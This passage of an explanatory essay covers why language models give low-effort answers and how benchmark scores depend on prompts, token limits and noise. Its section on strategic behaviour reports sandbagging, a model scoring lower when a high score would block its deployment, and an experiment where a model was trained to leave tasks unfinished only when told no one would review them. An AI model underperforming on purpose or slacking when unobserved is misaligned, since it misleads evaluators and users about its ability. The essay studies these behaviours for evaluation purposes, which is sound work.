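The fixed limit did most damage on the harder test, where the models needed more room. The penalties did all of their damage on the easier one. Part of the reason may lie in how this kind of training works. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces each one according to

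A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that the reward is R + λS, where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, S is higher for shorter answers, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If every sampled answer is correct, R is the same for all of them and drops out:

A = λ(S − average S) / (λ × standard deviation of S) = (S − average S) / standard deviation of S

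When the model always gets a question right, the penalty's strength, λ, cancels out, so even a tiny penalty pushes it towards shorter answers as hard as a large one would. This happens most often with easy questions. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's own method has the same property when every answer is correct, and it scored 88.7.

These experiments show that a length penalty can make a model do worse. The retrained model's answers would be low effort only if it could still do better when a user asked for more detail, and the experiments don't show that it could. A length penalty could explain why GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, discussed earlier, answered questions about primes with a single word, but OpenAI has not said whether it used one.

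### Imitation of human text

Programmers often write "the rest of the code stays the same" in tutorials and forum posts, because their readers already have the rest. A model trained to predict such text could learn that a placeholder is a normal way to continue a long program.

The evidence that models learn low effort during pre-training is indirect. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) found that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, reproduced known small bugs up to twice as often as the corrected code. The paper suggests that Codex learned these bugs from human programs, and models could learn to leave placeholders in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested a base model, which has had only pre-training, and concluded that refusals to write long texts come partly from pre-training, not just from later safety training.

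A more direct experiment shows that a model can learn two ways of working and use the wrong one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mix of answers, some that went straight to a solution and others that backtracked and checked. On arithmetic problems with altered rules, the models mostly went straight to a solution. Forcing the answer to start with a word like "Okay" made them backtrack and improved performance by up to 60%. The word contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to check their work. On factual questions about capital cities, the models instead reasoned more than they needed to.

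Nobody seems to have tested whether models learn to write placeholders from their training data by training one model on code that contains them and another on the same code without them. Researchers who tested other models for a seasonal pattern found little support for the winter break hypothesis, the best-known theory based on imitation.

### Instructions, formats and limits on reasoning

The effects of instructions and formats are easier to test because the model stays the same. Gauthier's switch to unified diffs cut the number of tasks with lazy comments by two thirds, and Anthropic traced a 3% drop on one evaluation to a line in Claude Code's system prompt. These experiments provide better evidence that the surrounding text matters than of why it does. A format may reduce omissions because the model has less to copy, or because the answer resembles text in which people don't leave gaps.

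A limit on reasoning can work in three ways. A cap on output cuts the model off. A lower effort setting, such as Anthropic's lower default for Claude Code, is an instruction to do less. A limit during training, such as the 4,000-token limit in the table above, teaches the model to stop early.

Allowing models to reason more may not be enough. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they tend to reason too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones.

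### Underthinking

A reasoning model can also write a great deal but abandon promising lines of thought too early, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. A word count wouldn't detect it, because underthinking usually makes a model write more.

In one example, the model QwQ-32B-Preview started with an approach that could have solved the problem. It dropped this approach after 411 tokens, went through 24 more, and guessed an answer after 7,681 tokens. Wang and colleagues measure the waste as the share of a wrong answer that comes after the first promising thought, which here is

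1 − 411 / 7,681 ≈ 0.95

On the AIME 2024 problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 used 225% more tokens on average in wrong answers than in correct ones and switched between thoughts 418% more often. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that underthinking is more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. But a model that lacks the ability to solve a problem would also try many approaches, so the correlation does not show that switching causes the mistakes.

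To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues checked whether the abandoned thoughts could have worked. They gave each thought to two other models, together with the correct answer, and asked whether it could lead there. More than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one thought that passed. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the check also passed about 18% of the wrong thoughts in a validation test. If its errors were independent, an answer with ten wrong thoughts and no good ones would still have at least one pass with probability

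1 − 0.82^10 ≈ 0.86

Their other experiment is more convincing. They lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought, which made the models less likely to switch to another. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems. DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. A prompt telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4%, but it also said to "keep responses brief", so it was a poor test of whether asking a model to persist helps.

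In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four models to persist with a line of thought. They found the points where a model had changed direction and made it continue its previous thought instead. If it then reached the right answer, they trained it to prefer that continuation to what it had originally written. The models used 19–35% fewer tokens on average, and their accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. The models also improved on programming problems, although the training used only mathematics. Some of the gain may have come simply from training on correct solutions, since every preferred continuation was correct and the originals did not have to be.

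However, switching to another line of reasoning is often the right decision. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on three kinds of puzzles where software can check whether a line of reasoning could still succeed. Of the switches that a search for words like "alternatively" would flag as underthinking, half abandoned a line that could no longer succeed.

When Qwen abandoned a hypothesis that could have worked, it was about as likely to finish with a wrong answer as in other attempts of the same length. It typically spent about a fifth of its tokens away from that hypothesis before returning to it or finishing. Committing to an answer that contradicted its own earlier results multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about ten. These measurements are rough, because human reviewers agreed with only 32% of the method's underthinking labels.

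Underthinking therefore occurs in some models, but it probably causes fewer wrong answers than the first figures suggested. In the puzzle study, it mostly wasted tokens, which can still prevent a model from reaching the answer when it has a strict token limit.

### Matching causes to cases

| Case | Likeliest cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 complaints, late 2023 | Unknown | OpenAI has not published a cause |
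| Placeholders in Aider | Edit format | Experiment on the same model, though several things changed at once |
| Essays that stop at about 1,000 words | Few long training examples | Experiment on a different model |
| Claude Code, from early March 2026 | Lower default effort | Anthropic's own tests |
| Claude Code, mid-April 2026 | Word limits in the system prompt | Anthropic removed the line and measured the effect |
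| Less reasoning on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles | Unknown | No experiment has isolated the cause |

In Gauthier's Aider tests in 2023, GPT-4 left placeholders even through the API, which doesn't use ChatGPT's system prompt, so that prompt cannot explain all of them. OpenAI responded with a new model, which suggests it thought the problem came from training. But the first three causes all arise in training, and no public evidence distinguishes between them.

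### Could any of this be strategic?

If a model is sandbagging, its performance should depend on the consequences it expects its score to have. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, the model scored lower after researchers told it that a high score would prevent its deployment. A non-strategic shortfall should instead vary with wording, length, format and token limits, even when these don't affect what happens after the test.

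The documented cases mostly show the second pattern. A longer program, a different edit format and the word "Okay" each led to far more omissions by GPT-4o, though none gave it a new reason to hide its ability. Claude Code's default effort setting and word limits applied to ordinary work for users, with no evaluator to influence. The simplest explanation for these cases is that the models were responding to the text and settings they were given.

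Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition may be an exception. Models did worse in it when success would fund something harmful, though this could also be explained without assuming that they held back strategically.

Most of these experiments never varied the consequences, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. A study that changes only the edit format can show that format matters, but it can't rule out that consequences matter too. The same model could also leave out code because a file is long and underperform on another test for strategic reasons.

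Ordinary testing can miss low effort that depends on whether a model's work will be reviewed. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to leave tasks unfinished only when told in its system prompt that nobody would review the response. Ten standard prompting tests could not distinguish it from a model without this habit. The researchers could tell the two apart by retraining a fraction of each model's parameters on examples of unfinished work, because the model with the hidden habit learned the behaviour faster.

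Kane and colleagues trained the habit into their model, so their result is not evidence that ordinary chat models have it. A model can also be trained to react to a phrase in the prompt without having any aim. But their experiment means that a model's good behaviour in routine tests is weak evidence of how much work it does when told that nobody is checking.

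## What one benchmark run can show

Any of these causes can lower a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a run usually ends in one number, such as 61%. Readers tend to treat that number as a measure of what the model can do, but it also depends on the condition of the run and on chance:

score = A + C + e

Here A is the model's average chance of success on tasks of this kind, under a condition that suits the model. C is the condition effect, the number of points that this run's prompt, edit format, effort setting, token limit and tools add or subtract. The noise, e, comes partly from sampling and partly from which tasks the benchmark includes.

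Suppose a model can solve 75% of such tasks but loses 15 points to an awkward answer format and gains 2 from good luck, so it scores 62%. A model that can solve only 62% would get the same score under a suitable condition with average luck. The number of tasks gives some idea of how large e could be, but the score alone contains no information about C.

### How large the noise is

If a model passes a task with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is

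SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On Aider's 89 refactoring tasks, one edit format scored 20% and the other 61%, with standard errors of 4.2 and 5.2 points. The standard error of the difference is √(4.2² + 5.2²), or about 6.7 points. The 41-point gap is about six times that, which is too large to be sampling noise.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but Aider's come from only nine projects, and tasks from the same project may be similar in difficulty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for such grouping nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics benchmark whose 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. It tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. If Aider's standard errors were doubled, the gap would still be about three times the standard error.

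### What repeated runs can't remove

Repeating a run reduces only part of the noise. If a model answers each question K times, Miller's analysis gives

SE² = (V_q + V_a / K) / n

where V_q is the variation in difficulty between questions and V_a is the average variation between answers to the same question. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V_q 1/12 and V_a 1/6. Four answers per question then halve the variance. Even unlimited answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the benchmark still has the same n questions.

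Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get rid of the noise. If a model gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it always gets it right at 0, and it always fails a question that it used to get right 40% of the time. Repeated runs now agree, but V_q in the example rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for a single run at a temperature of 1, and extra runs no longer reduce it.

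Neither method changes C. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average was 55%, give or take 3 points, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Another 16 runs would have made the average more precise but would not have closed the gap. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but could not identify them because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

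### How many tasks a small drop needs

In April 2026 Anthropic traced a 3% drop on one evaluation to a line in Claude Code's system prompt. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a drop of 3 percentage points from a score near 70%, using the usual 5% significance threshold and accepting a 20% risk of missing it. If the two runs use different tasks, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d² = 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0009 ≈ 3,700

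tasks, where d is the size of the drop. Few coding benchmarks are anywhere near that large.

Using the same tasks in both runs helps, because a task that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other. Let L be the share of tasks that the model passes only before the change and G the share that it passes only after it. The drop is L − G, and the number of tasks needed becomes

n = 7.84 × (L + G − d²) / d²

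| Tasks whose result changes | Passed only before | Passed only after | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 430 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 860 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,730 |
| 42% | 22.5% | 19.5% | 3,650 |

The last row roughly shows the case where the two results on each task are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. Using somewhat different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

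Collecting more answers per question also makes smaller differences detectable, within limits. Another of Miller's examples uses a benchmark with 198 questions, the same number as GPQA Diamond. With one answer per question, the smallest difference between two models that it can reliably detect is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it is 7.5 points, so a 3-point drop is still far too small to detect reliably.

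### How much the wording matters

Much of the early research on condition effects concerned prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts that included a few worked examples. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. How well a format worked for one model was a poor predictor of how well it worked for another.

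That is a problem for comparisons between models, even when every model gets the same prompt:

score₁ − score₂ = (A₁ − A₂) + (C₁ − C₂) + noise

When two models are compared, the effects of the test conditions cancel out only if the prompt suits both models equally well. *State of What Art?* (2024) therefore proposed testing each model with many wordings of the prompt. Someone interested in robustness would average each model's results, while someone choosing a model to build on would compare the scores the models get with their own best prompts.

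Later work found that some of this sensitivity came from the marking. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. One common method ignores what a model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. When another language model read the written answers and marked them, the standard deviation across templates was only half a point. (Hua and colleagues give the range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

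An average score can stay steady while results on individual questions change. When people checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, all 12 templates led to the same result on only 52% of the questions.

Newer models are also sensitive to small changes in a prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed questions without altering their meaning, for example by adding typos or spaces. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to the words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. These figures probably overstate the typical effect, because they record the worst of several changes and GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. But they ran each test only once and acknowledge that they can't separate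 the effect of the prompt from sampling noise, so some of those rankings might have changed on a second run with the same prompt.

Prompt wording seems to matter less when a model reasons more. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high effort with several prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant with 198 questions.

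The choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, had a larger effect. On a benchmark of real programming problems, changing the scaffold changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

### The token budget

Token limits can matter as much as scaffolds. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, set reasoning effort high, let the models submit answers repeatedly, and raised the total token limit well above the usual level:

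| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

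The FrontierMath result is rough because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems, so each is worth more than 8 points. The gains in software were small partly because the usual limits were already generous. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual limit was low, yet raising it made almost no difference.

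These gains required both extra tokens and the opportunity to use them. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. Few users could tell a model whether its answer is right on a question they need answered.

### Success and failure as evidence

A model that solves a hard task has shown that it can, unless it was lucky or had seen the answer. Luck is a serious possibility in multiple-choice tests. With four options and five attempts, guessing alone produces at least one correct answer with probability

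1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and counted a task as solvable by a model only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. These steps reduce the effect of lucky guesses, but leaked answers are harder to exclude. Epoch AI warns that models may have been trained on benchmark questions, and that a model with web access may find the original dataset online.

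A failure is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success, because the test conditions may have caused it. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, where random guessing gets 25%. The score was below chance because the model often failed to write its answer in the required form, and the software gave no points for those questions.

A low token limit can also make a model look unable to complete a whole task. AISI's simulated cyberattack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could.

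Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know which settings the model ran under. When Epoch AI requested three levels of reasoning effort for gpt-oss through an intermediary, one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the setting correctly, and the model performed the same there at all three levels. Anyone relying on that host could have concluded that effort made no difference to the model's performance.

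A model's failure is stronger evidence that it can't do a task when it fails under more conditions. If its score stops rising well before the token limit, the limit probably isn't the problem. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a score can also level off because of a timeout or a cap on the number of steps, so the evaluator has to check how the attempts ended.

### The best of ten conditions

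An evaluator who tries many conditions to avoid underestimating a model can easily overestimate it instead, just as picking the best of 11 EmotionPrompt sentences inflated the reported gains. Suppose ten conditions are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, bell-shaped noise. The highest score will exceed the true value, on average, by

∫ x × 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54 standard errors

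where φ is the bell curve, Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x, and the integral covers all values of x. With two conditions the excess is 0.56 standard errors, and with five it is 1.16. At a score of 70% on 198 questions, the standard error is 3.3 points, so the best of ten would be about 5 points too high. In practice the excess is somewhat smaller, because all ten conditions use the same questions and share the luck of that choice.

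As with EmotionPrompt, the remedy is to choose the condition on one set of tasks and report the score on another. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it chooses the scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs the model on a larger, separate test set.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 59 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it uses a model's highest score across effort settings and providers to capture the upper end of what the model can do. That makes sense when one setting is clearly better, as high effort often is. When the settings are equally good, taking the highest score adds a small upward bias, and models with more published results get more chances at a lucky score.

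The same problem can arise within a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. Giving credit for any correct submission measures whether the model can produce a correct answer, but a user also needs to know which answer to trust.

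### How evaluators report their runs

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model is likely to complete half the time. It runs each task six times and checks whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. METR (2026) calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly sampling task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. The intervals therefore account for related tasks as well as sampling noise.

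A benchmark can also become too easy to measure what a model can do. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

AISI now evaluates leading models at several token budgets and reports their success rate at each. The budget can greatly affect the result. One recent model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, measured at 80% reliability, was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, estimated progress was also about 60% faster at the larger budget.

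In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) notes that a score at a fixed budget is enough for most purposes if performance levels off early as the budget grows. If performance keeps rising, a report needs to include the curve, or at least its slope.

For most models, Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times and shows error bars of one standard error. It uses an empty system prompt and the default temperature, and publishes the full record of most runs.

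AI companies' own practice is less consistent. OpenAI has published a curve showing how the chance of solving a famous geometry problem rose with computing power. But when it tested o3 and o4-mini on a benchmark of 500 programming problems, it ran only 477 because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those, its score on the full set could be between 66.8% and 71.4%.

Developers' scores are often close to independent ones. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large were each within about one standard error of the developer's figure. Epoch AI cautions that its standard errors do not capture any systematic bias in its own method.

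### Does the best condition matter?

Most users accept the default settings, so a company choosing a model for its staff may learn more from a default run than from one with 10 million tokens per question. A low score caused by placeholders is a valid result for that purpose, since users will get the placeholders too.

Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know what it can do beyond its default setting, because an attacker can spend money and try many prompts. It is legitimate to use a benchmark to measure either default performance or what a model can do with more effort, but it is a mistake to use one score for both. For example, a failure at the default setting doesn't prove that a model is safe.

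Promising models a tip hardly changed their accuracy in experiments, but those experiments tested only one kind of added text, mostly on short tasks with exact answers. They don't show that current models already perform about as well as they can, or that C is usually small. Edit formats, scaffolds and token budgets have each changed scores by more than ten points. Evaluators can reasonably spend little time on tips, but they can't ignore the rest of the condition.

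In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) propose roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. On this view, a failure is evidence that the model lacks the capability only if the model was trying.

A chat model has no obvious equivalent of a person's decision to try, so an evaluator needs some sign of effort other than success. Otherwise any failure could be dismissed as a lack of trying, and no evidence could show that a model lacked a capability. One workable test is whether the answer attempts the whole task and ends because the work is finished. A program with a stub where a function should be fails this test, while a complete list of Tower of Hanoi moves with an illegal one in the middle passes it and is therefore evidence of inability.

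"Reliably" also needs a threshold. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people roughly two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether GPT-5 counts as capable of a task in the mixed group depends on how often it has to succeed.

Philosophers have long raised a difficulty for definitions of this kind. A person with a severe phobia might be able to pick up a snake if they tried, but be unable to bring themselves to try. The small Qwen model is a similar case. It wrote 15,651 words after researchers blocked its end marker, but no ordinary request had got it to write at length. People who disagree about whether it had the capability all along can still agree on what it did under each condition, so a report that names the condition is useful to both sides.

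### What a report of a score should state

| Information | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and date | Whether anything changed between two runs |
| Number of tasks, any left out, and which are related | How large the standard error is |
| Full prompt, tools, answer format, effort setting, temperature and token limit | Which condition the score describes |
| Runs per task, and whether the score uses the average, last or best answer | How much comes from luck or selection |
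| How the evaluator chose the condition, and on which tasks | Whether the score is the best of many attempts |
| Scores at two or more token budgets | Whether the model might do better with more |
| Failures by type: wrong, unfinished, badly formatted, cut off or refused | How much of the shortfall could be low effort |
| Checks for leaked answers and cheating | Whether the successes show ability |

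Most of this takes little space to report, as an invented example shows. A model solved 70% of 500 tasks, averaged over four runs at high effort with a limit of 1 million tokens. The standard error was about 2 points. The evaluator chose the prompt on 50 other tasks. Of all attempts, 6% ended with unfinished code and 2% at the token limit. With a limit of 4 million tokens, the score was 71%. A reader can infer that a larger budget would probably gain little more, but a prompt or edit format that prevented unfinished code might add up to 6 points.
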